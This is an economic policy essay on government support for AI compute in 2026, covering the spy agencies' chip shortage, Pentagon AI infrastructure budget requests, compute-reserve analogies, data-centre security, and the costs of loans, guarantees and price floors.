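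To work out a real minimum, a government would list the jobs it could not do without in a crisis, then estimate how much compute each needs and how soon it has to finish. A shorter deadline means a job needs more chips at once. A job that needs 10 million hours of chip time takes about 60,000 chips if it has to be done in a week, but only about 4,600 if it can take three months. Nvidia's B200 chip rented for about $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), so the job would cost roughly $95 million with either deadline. A defence ministry could easily afford that, but it might struggle to find 60,000 free chips in a week.

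Kooi models a war between America and China over Taiwan and estimates how much more valuable each industry's productive capacity would become. In the scenario where only trade between Taiwan and America collapses, extra capacity at home is most valuable in semiconductors. The exercise ranks industries by the value of a bit more investment, so it doesn't produce a minimum level of capacity either, but it does start from a specific war.

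The same method gives an argument for data centres. Kooi finds that governments should give larger subsidies to equipment whose price would rise more in a conflict. If a war cut off Taiwan's chip factories, chips already installed in America would become much more valuable because nobody could quickly make more. But chip factories in America would help with the shortage for longer, because the installed chips would wear out.

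### Insurance and the option to expand

The best economic case for spending ahead of demand treats it as insurance. Murphy and Topel (2013), in *Some Basic Economics of National Security*, argue that the best security investments may have very low expected returns. A household buys fire insurance, even though it will probably lose money on the policy, because the policy pays out when the household most needs help. Likewise, a government can reasonably buy equipment it hopes never to use.

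This justifies accepting a low return, but only down to a point. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a cyberattack that would do $1 trillion of damage, and spare compute would prevent a tenth of that damage. The expected saving is $1 billion a year. A cautious government might pay $2 billion a year for that, but $10 billion would be hard to defend. Murphy and Topel count public health and protecting supplies of natural resources as national security too, so spending on data centres competes with spending on vaccine factories as well as missiles.

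They also think governments should use a low interest rate to value future security benefits, according to Chicago Booth's account of their model, *Are Supply Chains Holding Back Productivity Growth?* Cutting the rate from 7% to 2% raises the present value of a benefit six years away by a third, but makes a benefit fifty years away worth eleven times as much. AI servers last about six years and a power line can last for decades, so a low rate strengthens the case for funding power lines far more than the case for funding servers.

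Murphy and Topel's most useful point for AI is that capacity that can expand quickly once a threat becomes clear is valuable when nobody knows how serious the threat will be. Kooi reaches a similar conclusion about flexibility, and gives the example of a gas terminal, which lets a country switch suppliers, whereas a pipeline ties it to one. AI chips are unusually flexible because the same chips can serve shoppers one day and look for flaws in the power grid's software the next, if somebody has arranged the switch in advance.

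Suppose a government might need 5 extra units in an emergency. Keeping them idle costs 50 a year. The government could instead pay commercial owners 1 a year per unit for the right to take over their chips, plus compensation of 20 per unit in any year when it uses that right. If an emergency comes once in twenty years, this costs an average of 10 a year, half in fees and half in compensation. Keeping idle chips is cheaper only if emergencies occur in more than 45% of years.

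A right to take over commercial capacity works only if that capacity exists. In the weak-demand example the market builds 2 units, so a government with the right to take over 5 could get only 2. This is a decent argument for some support in a slump. Banks and hospitals may also need their compute in the same emergency, and an enemy could attack the data centres.

A government could also pay in advance for whatever takes longest, such as permits, grid connections and transformers, and buy the chips later. This avoids owning chips that go out of date, but getting chips at short notice is slow when they are scarce. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, reports that some buyers waited up to a year for systems, so a building with a good power supply but no chips wouldn't be much help in a crisis that lasted a month.

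Murphy and Topel warn that being able to respond later may make people less careful now. Chicago Booth gives the example that a government might neglect diplomacy to prevent conflict. Similarly, officials who expect to use AI to search for software flaws in an emergency may put off fixing the ones they already know about.

### Was demand or capacity short in 2026?

The right policy depends on whether demand for AI data centres is strong or weak, and in the autumn of 2026 it looked strong.

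CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, told investors it was largely sold out through 2027 (Thoelcke, 2026). Oracle had 97.9% of its AI chips in use and renewed expiring contracts at prices 20% higher. Amazon's chief executive said its cloud capacity was booked for the rest of the year and most of the next (Bishop, 2026). Its cloud sales then grew 39.3% in the third quarter, the fastest rate in nearly five years (Amazon, 2026). Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them (Sevilla, 2026).

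Prices are better evidence of demand than bookings, since sellers have a reason to talk up their bookings. CoreWeave's prices for two older generations of Nvidia chips rose 30% to 50% in one quarter. Old chips should get cheaper as better ones arrive, so customers must have been short of alternatives. The higher prices also ease the financing problem behind Friar's remark about a backstop, because chips that earn money for longer are better security for a loan.

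One reason to doubt the strength of demand is that part of it relies on credit from Nvidia, the company selling the chips. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, attributes $47.5 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in quarterly data-centre sales to AI labs and neoclouds, companies like CoreWeave that specialise in renting out AI chips. He thinks these buyers need Nvidia's financial help, and their share of sales fell from 45.3% to 44.1% as Nvidia tightened its terms. This is a small drop over one quarter, but a larger cut in Nvidia's financing could reveal how much of the demand depended on it.

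Customers' spending on AI may also be growing more slowly than their use of it. From October to November, paid use of large models rose 79% while average prices fell 39%, so spending rose only 8%, compared with 40% the month before, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). One month doesn't prove much, but if this pattern continued, labs would need ever more compute without earning much more to pay for it, and a shortage of chips could give way to a shortage of paying customers.

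D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon spent $42.4 billion more cash than it took in over twelve months. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the company pays for a data centre years before it has collected all the rent. But it makes construction depend on the company's confidence in future demand, which can disappear quickly. Some forecasters had already become more cautious. Thoelcke quotes one investor who had expected $7 trillion of data-centre spending by 2030 and now thought it might be $3 trillion to $4 trillion.

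Still, capacity was already short in late 2026, and a slump was only a possibility. A shortage doesn't by itself support the fourth premise, because if customers are queuing to pay, companies want to build more for purely commercial reasons. The question is then what is stopping them.

### Would public money add anything?

Lack of money doesn't seem to be stopping the leading labs, at least, from expanding their compute. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to the growth of frontier compute. Anthropic is one of the most successful companies in the industry, so the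 conclusion may not hold for a small neocloud with heavy debts.

A subsidy is worth its cost only if it adds capacity that companies would not have built anyway, a condition economists call additionality. This is hard to meet in a boom. In the strong-demand example, a subsidy of about 0.7 a unit raises the country's capacity to the best total, 10.7 units. But if the government can't tell which data centres would have been built without the subsidy, it has to pay it on all of them. That costs 7.1 a year, mostly for the 10 units that companies would have built anyway.

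Companies and their customers receive most of this money, so it isn't lost. But taxes damage the economy by discouraging some work and investment. If each 1 of tax does 0.2 of damage, raising 7.1 does 1.4 of damage, which is over four times the net gain of 0.3. A smaller subsidy wouldn't help, because the damage from the tax would still exceed the gain. In the weak-demand example, raising 17.8 for the subsidy does 3.6 of damage, but the net gain from the extra capacity is 8.3, so the policy is still worthwhile.

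These examples assume that companies can always build another unit for 10, but in 2026 they often couldn't. Nvidia told investors in August that its sales would double the next year if it met its customers' forecasts, but that it expected growth of only about 70% because its suppliers couldn't keep up. Martin puts the gap at more than $100 billion. By November Nvidia had raised its own growth forecast to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). Customers in a queue have a reason to exaggerate what they need, so the true gap may be smaller.

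Nvidia's biggest constraint was memory chips, which had become far more expensive than it expected. For Broadcom, which also makes AI chips, it was a shortage of sites to house them. Its chief executive said the company could ship significantly more, but wondered whether customers would have sites ready in time (Millward, *Broadcom Q3 Results*, 2026). The investment bank Jefferies estimated that in 2025 the world had 8.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity to meet demand for 21.1, and blamed shortages of labour, equipment and power (ANI, *AI Data Center Demand Outstrips Supply by 12 GW*, 2026).

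When supply is fixed, a subsidy mostly raises prices. If factories in the strong-demand example can produce only 10 units, a subsidy of 2 a unit makes buyers willing to pay 12 instead of 10, so sellers charge 12. The government spends 20 and the country still has 10 units.

If only some buyers get the subsidy, they take chips from other buyers, which economists call crowding out. Some of the buyers who lose chips might be abroad, in which case America would gain capacity, though many of Nvidia's foreign customers are in allied countries. Others might be doing security work, including American agencies that are already short of chips. If the aim is to move chips from advertising to defence, the government can buy the chips directly.

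Guarantees have the same problem. If a neocloud can't finance an order while Nvidia is sold out, another buyer will probably take the chips. A federal guarantee would then change who owns the data centre without adding to the country's compute. It would add compute only if so many buyers lost their financing that chips went unsold.

Supply isn't fixed for long, though. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, a subsidy that managed to raise sales by 10% would bring them to a level they would have reached about five and a half weeks later anyway.

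Public money is more likely to add capacity further back in the supply chain than in data centres themselves. A company thinking of building a transformer factory has to worry that the boom will end before the factory has paid for itself, and a long-term government order could remove that worry. The transformers would be useful to the grid even if AI demand collapsed. But as with data centres, the test is whether public money builds something that companies would not have built anyway. Memory prices were so high in late 2026 that chipmakers already had a strong reason to build more memory plants, and a government that paid them to do it might only have been paying for plants they had already planned.

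## How much compute does a government need for its own security work?

People draw three conclusions from the security argument, and the most modest is that the state should buy the compute its own spies and soldiers need. A shortage of compute at American agencies in 2026 supported this conclusion.

### Why secret work needs its own data centres

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. The networks had too few of the Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips that those versions need, according to the story, which ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*.

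The agencies can't simply rent the chips from an ordinary data centre. Classified networks never connect to the public internet, so a model has to run on machines inside the network. Those machines sit in separate buildings with stricter security rules, and the people who maintain them need clearances. Cloud companies can't quickly convert a commercial site to this standard. Grace Blackwell chips also need a lot of electricity and liquid cooling, which an older secure building may not have.

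An analyst could ask a commercial model a question over an unclassified network, but former intelligence officials told the Times that this might expose secrets. Even a question with no classified document attached can reveal what an agency is interested in.

The shortage arose because the agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years for facilities that could house the current chips. A subsidy for commercial data centres would not have prevented this budgeting failure.

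The NSA also needed its own deal with OpenAI before it could use ChatGPT, whatever chips it used, because OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the agency. Anthropic's Mythos model could run on the older generation of chips, and the White House chief of staff let the NSA keep using it even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. For some work, a contract for a model that runs on existing machines is a much cheaper fix than a new data centre.

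### What the agencies asked for

The White House approved a secret $9 billion request for chips for the spy agencies and moved another $800 million from other uses to get some capacity sooner. Both figures come from unnamed current and former officials. A White House spokesman refused to discuss the shortage and complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims".

The Pentagon's request is public and much bigger. In the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, the Pentagon asked for $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". An attachment divides the money into three lines:

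| Who would spend it | Type of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Equipment | $29.5 billion |
| Defense Information Systems Agency | Operations and maintenance | $12.3 billion |
| Defense Information Systems Agency | Equipment | $4.2 billion |
| Total | | $46.0 billion |

DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* also describes a $29.5 billion plan called the "AI Arsenal", which would pay for hardened data centres at several sites and their first AI supercomputers. The amount exactly matches the first line of the table, and both plans are for government-owned AI infrastructure. The AI Arsenal is almost certainly part of the $46 billion, so adding the two figures would count the same money twice.

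Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* notes that the $4.2 billion line had no funding in the previous two years. A new programme of this size needs a good explanation, but the overview describes the whole $46 billion in one paragraph. In it, the Pentagon complains that different offices bought scattered clusters of chips separately, which it calls inefficient and unsustainable. The overview gives no number of chips, list of tasks or deadline, so an outsider can't work out the minimum the armed forces need. More detailed plans may be classified.

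At late November's rental price, $9 billion would rent roughly 108,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for a year. That is enough for each of 100,000 analysts to have one, and one chip can serve many people. This seems ample for helping analysts search files and write reports, but it might not be enough to read everything the agencies intercept. Secure buildings also cost more than ordinary ones, although chips that the government buys last for several years. At the same price, the Pentagon's $46 billion would rent about 550,000 chips for a year, which is harder to justify without knowing what they would be used for.

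### What happened in Congress

All $46 billion depended on one bill. The Pentagon put it in a $350 billion package for budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Regular defence spending goes through a separate annual bill. The House version of that bill, described in Breaking Defense's *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (2026), did not include the package.

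In June, Senate appropriators, who write the annual spending bills, played down the chances of another reconciliation bill for defence (Novelly 2026, *'A terrible risk'*). In July, the House Budget Committee advanced a much smaller package with $73 billion for defence and intelligence (Yaffee 2026, *Mike Rogers supports reconciliation package to fund the military*). Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, wanted the money to refill munitions stocks and pay for operations in Venezuela and Iran. Republicans had passed two reconciliation bills by mid-November, but this package was not one of them.

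Then the Republicans lost the midterm elections. On 19 November Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quoted Rogers as saying that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen". He thought any smaller bill would have to deal with the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reported House Republicans as saying that the Senate's plan could not pass without spending cuts, though the Senate majority leader still called reconciliation an option. Democrats take over both chambers in January. *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) reported that the presumed next chairman of Rogers's committee was talking about a $1 trillion cap. The Pentagon had asked for $1.45 trillion in all.

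Some of the money could still come through the annual bill. Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation requests into their version. But going by the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, roughly $59 billion of that is for new munitions contracts, missile defence, F-35 fighters and drones. Even if the rest were all for AI compute, it would cover less than a quarter of the $46 billion. So in early December the Pentagon had no likely source for most of the money. The spy agencies' $9 billion is harder to trace, because most of the intelligence budget is secret.

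The appropriators also objected to paying for long-term needs with one-time money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress provided it. It argues that suppliers need steady orders before they will expand. The objection was mainly about weapons, but it applies at least as well to compute. If $20 billion of the $46 billion were spent on chips that last six years, the Pentagon would need about $3.3 billion a year to replace them.

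Hardware was also getting more attention than the software that runs on it. In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency spending, mostly for defence. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) finds no dedicated money in the request for the AI software that President Trump had just ordered the armed forces to adopt. Military commands mostly buy such software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and the Iran war had drained those accounts. Lackey acknowledges that his company sells this kind of software. Still, Maven was useful in Iran because of the work put into adopting it, and building a data centre doesn't replace that work.

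### Is compute like oil?

Four days after the Times report, OpenAI's Christopher Lehane wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress about "strategic compute". Lehane (2026) uses the term to mean a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff that the government can use whenever it needs to run a frontier model. New models arrive every few months, but data centres take much longer to build, so he wants the government to secure the capacity in advance. He asks for something more lasting than a "one time funding request" but doesn't name a sum. OpenAI would benefit, since the agencies had lacked the chips to run its newest models.

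Lehane compares strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which Congress created in 1975 after an Arab oil embargo. The government stores crude oil in underground salt caverns and can release it when supplies fail. Lehane concedes that there are "distinctions" between oil and compute but doesn't discuss them, though they would greatly affect what a compute reserve costs.

Chips are harder to stockpile than oil because they become outdated. Oil that has spent twenty years in a cavern is about as useful as new oil, but Nvidia usually releases a better chip every year. The spy agencies already had older chips when they ran short of ones that could run the newest ChatGPT. They would have had the same problem in 2026 if the government had filled a warehouse with the best chips of 2023.

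Oil can also be stored and burned later, while an hour of unused chip time is lost. A government that kept 60,000 chips idle all year for the one-week job in the previous section would give up about $5 billion in rent to be ready for work that needs about $95 million of chip time.

The two reserves would also serve different people. When the government releases oil, it mostly sells or lends it to companies, which helps hold down prices for everyone. Strategic compute, as Lehane describes it, would stay under government control for the government's own work, so it would be more like a navy's fuel depot than a national oil reserve. A depot can be well worth having, but its size should depend on the navy's fuel use rather than the whole country's.

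The comparison fits better when supply is lost suddenly, as it could be in a war over Taiwan. That risk is a good reason to have the capacity early, but not to leave it idle.

Lehane's best example is Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and was able to run OpenAI's o3 model on its Venado supercomputer because the machine was already there. But Venado is not really a reserve, since a supercomputer like it can do research every day and switch to urgent work when necessary.

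### Owning, leasing or reserving

The spy agencies mostly lease their compute. They run their classified models on networks that belong to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, which announced a $50 billion upgrade of its government services in 2025. Under a lease, Amazon has to find cleared staff and bears the risk that the chips go out of date. But the agencies have to wait for Amazon to build. Even with immediate funding, they would have faced a long delay before their cloud providers could install Grace Blackwell chips in classified data centres.

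The Pentagon wants to own more of its compute. By buying for all the services together, it hopes to get better prices and avoid duplication. Sharing could also save money, because one command can use the chips when another doesn't need them. Ownership also stops a supplier from giving the capacity to a customer who pays more. But owning chips doesn't give the government the right to run a company's models, so the NSA needs separate contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the money in the $46 billion plan is for sites that contractors would own and run.

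In a mixed arrangement, companies build data centres on military land. Raw Story's *'It's just not right'* (2026) describes the Pentagon leasing land on bases to private data-centre companies, which has annoyed some members of Congress. Picon (2026), in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*, reports that the House added a requirement for scrutiny of such projects to its defence spending bill. *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026) reports that the Army received 200 proposals when it asked industry for ideas, and that it was going ahead with data centres. A base offers land and guards, which is useful if the armed forces get some of the compute, but otherwise the base is just a cheap site for a commercial data centre.

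Priority access, the right to take over commercial chips when necessary, is the cheapest way to prepare for a rare emergency. The DX rating that the USCC proposed for AI could also get the government new chips sooner.

Commercial chips can't do classified work at short notice, so how much an agency saves by reserving priority access to them instead of owning its own depends on how much of its work is classified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency needs 100 units of compute all year and 400 during one month of crisis. Owning a unit costs 10 a year. Priority access to a unit costs 1 a year, plus compensation at a rate of 20 a year while the agency is using it.

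| How much of the extra crisis work is secret | Units to own | Units to reserve | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 400 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Half | 250 | 150 | 2,900 |
| None | 100 | 300 | 1,800 |

Secrecy more than doubles the bill here, so an agency can save a lot by deciding in advance which jobs have to be secret. Reading intercepted messages has to be, but looking for flaws in widely used commercial software often doesn't need to be secret until the search finds something. The table somewhat overstates the cost of owning, because the extra units can do less urgent work for the other eleven months.

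Relying on commercial sites also has a political drawback, because once the armed forces depend on a company's data centre, the government has a reason to take the company's side against its neighbours. In a Mississippi lawsuit, opponents argue that data centres there operate illegally and pollute the surrounding area. The Justice Department replied that national security requires them, according to *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026).

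### Data centres as targets

In March 2026, within weeks of the start of the Iran war, news outlets reported drone strikes on Amazon data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues had expected states to attack data centres to stop a rival from building superintelligence, but an enemy has a simpler reason to attack them if armies and banks keep their computing there. Many more attackers can obtain cheap drones than hypersonic missiles.

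One defence is to spread the compute over more sites. Suppose a country must still have 8 units of capacity after an enemy has destroyed any two of its data centres:

| Number of equal sites | Units at each site | Total to build | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

To have enough compute after losing any two sites, a country with three sites has to build three times what it needs, while a country with ten has to build only a quarter extra. Most security work can be split across sites because it consists of running finished models, and each site can run its own copy. Training a frontier model is harder to divide because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

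Spreading compute across many small sites has drawbacks. Each site needs guards, cleared staff and a power supply, so ten small data centres cost more per unit of compute than three large ones. An enemy could also send more drones, or hit a power station that several sites share. Nor does spreading the compute out protect it from a hacker who can get into all the sites over the same network.

The Pentagon's $46 billion plan would partly do this, with regional centres inside and outside the continental United States, placed with the commands that would use them, and smaller containers of equipment that troops could take into the field. A centre near an overseas command keeps working if an enemy cuts the cables to America, but it is closer to the enemy's drones. The AI Arsenal buildings would be hardened, and the Pentagon separately asked for $14.4 billion for defence against drones, including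 protection for more than 250 sites. That request was in the same $350 billion package as the data centres, so the package's difficulties affected both the data centre money and much of the money to protect bases from drones. The Senate's annual bill does include $500 million for passive defences against drones and $2 billion for a counter-drone task force.

The attacks strengthen the case for spending public money on protecting data centres more than for subsidising their construction. Air defence is a public good, unlike a commercial data centre, and a cloud company can't set up its own. A government might reasonably defend a data centre that its army and hospitals depend on without paying for any of the chips inside.

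### Set against private spending

Even if none of the 2026 requests overlap, they total $55.8 billion, about what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend on capital goods every four weeks that year. Amazon's upgrade of its government cloud is bigger than the Pentagon's request.

Purchases on this scale could matter to one supplier, especially if it could borrow against a long government contract. But even the agencies' whole $55.8 billion would cover less than four months of the spending OpenAI was discussing in 2025.

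They would do still less to keep the industry building through a slump. If the four companies halved their spending, it would fall by about $365 billion a year. To replace that, the government would have to buy more than six times as much each year as its agencies asked for in 2026. The agencies have not shown that they have enough work even for the chips they requested.

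## How can a government support data-centre building, and what does each method cost?

If a government wants more data centres than its military and intelligence agencies can use, it has to help pay for ones that serve other users. The fifth premise of the security argument is that it can do this at acceptable cost. It could lend money, promise to buy computing capacity, cut taxes, take shares, or provide land and power. The United States has recently done almost all of these for other industries. The methods differ in how much the state pays at the start, but it matters more who loses money if a project fails.

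### Loans and guarantees

A government can lend to a company directly or guarantee a bank's loan to it. Either way, taxpayers bear most of the loss if the company fails.

Two American offices do most of the relevant lending. The Energy Department's Loan Programs Office finances power plants and grid equipment, and the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital finances industries that the armed forces depend on. The Energy Department has finalised its loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. OpenAI's discussions about guarantees for chip factories had not led to a formal application by November 2025. A nuclear plant is much better security for a loan than a data centre full of chips, because its owner can sell the electricity to other customers for decades.

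A loan costs the government much less than the sum lent, because most borrowers repay. Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, an agency has to estimate the credit subsidy cost, which is the expected long-run cost of the loan or guarantee. The agency forecasts all payments to and from the government, including interest, fees, defaults and recoveries after default, and converts them into today's money using the interest rates the Treasury pays. Before the agency can lend, Congress has to provide only the subsidy cost, not the full sum.

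If a government charges no fee for a guarantee, its expected loss is the sum guaranteed, times the chance of default, times the share it can't recover, ignoring the timing of payments. For example, if it guarantees $10 billion and could recover 40% of that by selling the company's assets, it would lose $6 billion in a default. With a 20% chance of default, the expected loss is $1.2 billion. If it could recover only 10%, the expected loss would be $1.8 billion.

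A recovery of 10% is plausible when the assets are ageing chips. In August 2026, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, closed a $2.6 billion loan secured on chips. The loan runs for about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). If CoreWeave couldn't find new customers in the fourth year, its lenders would be left with four-year-old chips that few people wanted to rent.

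A guarantee lowers the interest the company pays. If it could borrow the $10 billion at 5% instead of 9%, it would save $400 million a year, or $2 billion over five years. But if the government charged $360 million a year for the guarantee, enough to cover its expected loss of $1.8 billion over the same period, the company would be only $40 million a year better off. So a guarantee makes a large difference to the company only if the government charges too little for the risk or private lenders charge too much. Lenders may well charge too much in a panic, but there was little sign of one in 2026.

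### When all the borrowers fail together

Expected loss is a good guide to the cost of many unrelated loans, such as mortgages in different towns. It is less reliable for data-centre loans because most of the borrowers depend on the same few AI labs and cloud companies, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt nearly all of them.

Suppose a government guarantees ten data centres for $10 billion each, with the same 20% chance of default and 10% recovery. The average loss is $18 billion whether the borrowers fail separately or together, but the risk is very different:

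| | Defaults unrelated | All default together |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $18 billion | $18 billion |
| Chance of no loss at all | 11% | 80% |
| Chance of losing $45 billion or more | 3% | 20% |
| Chance of losing the full $90 billion | One in ten million | One in five |

Real borrowers would fall in between. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a slump, in which 80% of borrowers default and the government recovers 10% of the defaulted debt because everyone is selling chips at once. Without a slump, 5% default and the government recovers 40%. Each borrower still has a 20% chance of default overall. The government should expect to lose $72 billion on the ten guarantees in a slump and $3 billion otherwise, for an average of $16.8 billion weighted by probability. If it had set aside that average, it would be about $55 billion short in a slump.

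An official who estimated the risk from the records of a boom would also badly underestimate the cost, putting it at 3 cents per dollar guaranteed when the true cost in this example is about 17 cents.

Official accounting assigns loans like these a lower cost than a private investor would. Investors charge extra for loans that tend to go bad in recessions, when losses are hardest to bear, but an agency that uses Treasury interest rates leaves this charge out. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, also publishes "fair-value" estimates that include it. Some economists prefer the official method because a government can spread losses over many taxpayers and years. That argument is reasonable for a small programme but weaker for guarantees that would cost the most when tax revenue was already falling.

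Congress also has less control over the final cost than the rules suggest. If an agency later finds that a group of loans will cost more than it estimated, the Treasury covers the difference without another vote.

### The Pentagon's lending office

According to ProPublica, the Trump administration raised the Office of Strategic Capital's lending authority from about $1 billion to $200 billion. The legal basis for the increase is Public Law 119-21, the tax and spending act that Republicans passed in 2025.

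In April 2026 the Department of War asked Congress for $20 billion to cover the office's credit subsidy costs, or 10 cents per dollar of the full $200 billion of lending. Ten cents would cover a default rate of about one in six if the office recovered 40% of each failed loan, but only one in nine if it recovered 10%. The office also lends for mines, drones and chips, so its average cost is a poor guide to the cost of a data-centre loan. If every loan cost 18 cents per dollar, as the data-centre guarantee does with 10% recovery, the $20 billion would support only about $111 billion of lending.

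The $20 billion was in the same $350 billion package as the Pentagon's AI data centres, so by December it too had no likely source of funding. Without it, the office has to lend from whatever subsidy money Congress has already provided. The $200 billion is therefore a ceiling and not a sum the office has ready to lend.

The US Department of Defense has discussed lending about $5 billion to Fluidstack, which builds and runs AI data centres, the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026. According to a Chinese account of that story, 凤凰网's *美国国防部拟向AI云计算公司Fluidstack提供50亿美元贷款，强化本土数据中心供应链* (2026), the money would strengthen the American supply chain for data centres and the manufacture of components. It would not directly pay for a new data centre.

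A federal loan for components is a better use of public money than another data centre, since shortages of parts and power were holding back construction. But Fluidstack doesn't seem short of private investment. It had raised $830 million and then another $1.5 billion, at a valuation of about $18 billion, and Google supports some of its data-centre leases, which lowers Fluidstack's borrowing costs. If Fluidstack would have paid for the components anyway, the loan frees its own cash to build data centres. The office would need to know which factories would not exist without the loan.

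The office has mostly made conditional commitments. It offers a company terms, but the money doesn't move until the company meets the conditions and both sides sign a final agreement. Its best-known deals and talks were at these stages:

| Company | What it makes | Amount | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP Materials | Rare earths | $150 million | Closed in 2025 |
| Vulcan Elements | Rare-earth magnets | $620 million | Conditional commitment, November 2025 |
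| Wolfspeed | Silicon carbide chips | Up to $1.5 billion | Conditional commitment, October 2026 |
| PsiQuantum | Quantum computers | Up to $150 million | Conditional commitment, October 2026 |
| Fluidstack | Data centres | About $5 billion | Talks, September 2026 |
| Hadrian | Precision parts for weapons | $15 billion, which the Pentagon disputes | Talks, November 2026 |

In late November, *As Audits and Investigations Loom, the Pentagon Negotiates a $15B Loan* (Dewey, 2026) described the Hadrian loan as ten times the office's largest deal so far. Wolfspeed's $1.5 billion deal matches that largest deal, so the Fluidstack loan had presumably not gone through by then. However, a Pentagon spokesperson said there were other, unannounced multibillion-dollar deals.

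The Pentagon already cites AI in justifying loans that have little to do with data centres. When it announced a loan to Wolfspeed, whose chips control electric power in cars, weapons and other equipment, it spoke of "advancing U.S. supremacy in the SI era". "SI" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. *Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital Pledges $1.5 Billion Conditional Loan to Wolfspeed* (2026) reproduces the statement.

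The bank JPMorgan expected AI infrastructure to need up to $4.1 trillion of financing by 2030, about twenty times the whole $200 billion. The office could help one transformer supplier or one struggling data-centre company a great deal, but it couldn't replace the industry's private lenders.

### Purchase commitments and price floors

A government can also promise to buy. It might rent a data centre's chips for several years, or set a price floor, under which it pays the difference whenever the market price falls below an agreed level. The company can then borrow against that promise. Unlike a lender, the government pays nothing if the company never delivers. The owners and their banks therefore bear the risk that construction goes wrong, while the government bears the risk that nobody else wants the product.

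The best American example is the Pentagon's 2025 deal with MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare-earth mine. Rare earths go into the magnets in missiles, aircraft and electric motors, and Chinese producers had driven prices so low that American ones struggled to survive. Under the deal, which has closed, the Pentagon guaranteed MP a price of $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years, when the market price was around $60. It also agreed to buy the magnets from a new factory and bought $400 million of preferred shares, which could give it about 15% of the company.

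At a market price of $60 a kilogram, the $110 floor costs the government $50 million for every thousand tonnes. If the price rises above $110, the government pays nothing and gets a share of the gain. This arrangement makes sense when a rival can flood the market to ruin domestic producers.

A price floor would work much less well for compute than for rare earths, because an hour on today's best chip will be less useful in ten years, while a kilogram of rare earths will be as useful as it is now. Suppose the government guaranteed $5 an hour for each of 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips, which rented for $9.52 an hour in late November 2026. If rents then fell 30% a year because better chips arrived, the price would drop below the floor within two years. By the end of the third year it would be about $3.27, and the guarantee would cost about $1.5 billion a year, even without a slump in AI. China also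 isn't flooding the market with cheap chip time.

A rental contract is better because the government gets computing power for its money. It could also fill gaps in private demand. For example, CoreWeave's customer contracts end two years before its debt is due, so the government could promise to rent the chips in the fourth and fifth years if nobody else did. Agencies could use them for work such as searching public software for flaws. But the promise would be most expensive in a slump, and chips that old might not run the models the agencies wanted.

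American budget law also makes long commitments difficult. Agencies generally can't promise money that Congress hasn't provided, and multiyear defence contracts are usually limited to five years. A lender will give less weight to a promise that a future Congress might not fund.

### Paying under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act dates from 1950, when the United States was mobilising for the Korean War. Title I, the basis for priority ratings like DX, lets the government have its orders filled first but doesn't increase supply. Title III can add capacity through grants, loans, guarantees and purchase commitments for industries that defence depends on. The Pentagon used Title III for MP Materials.

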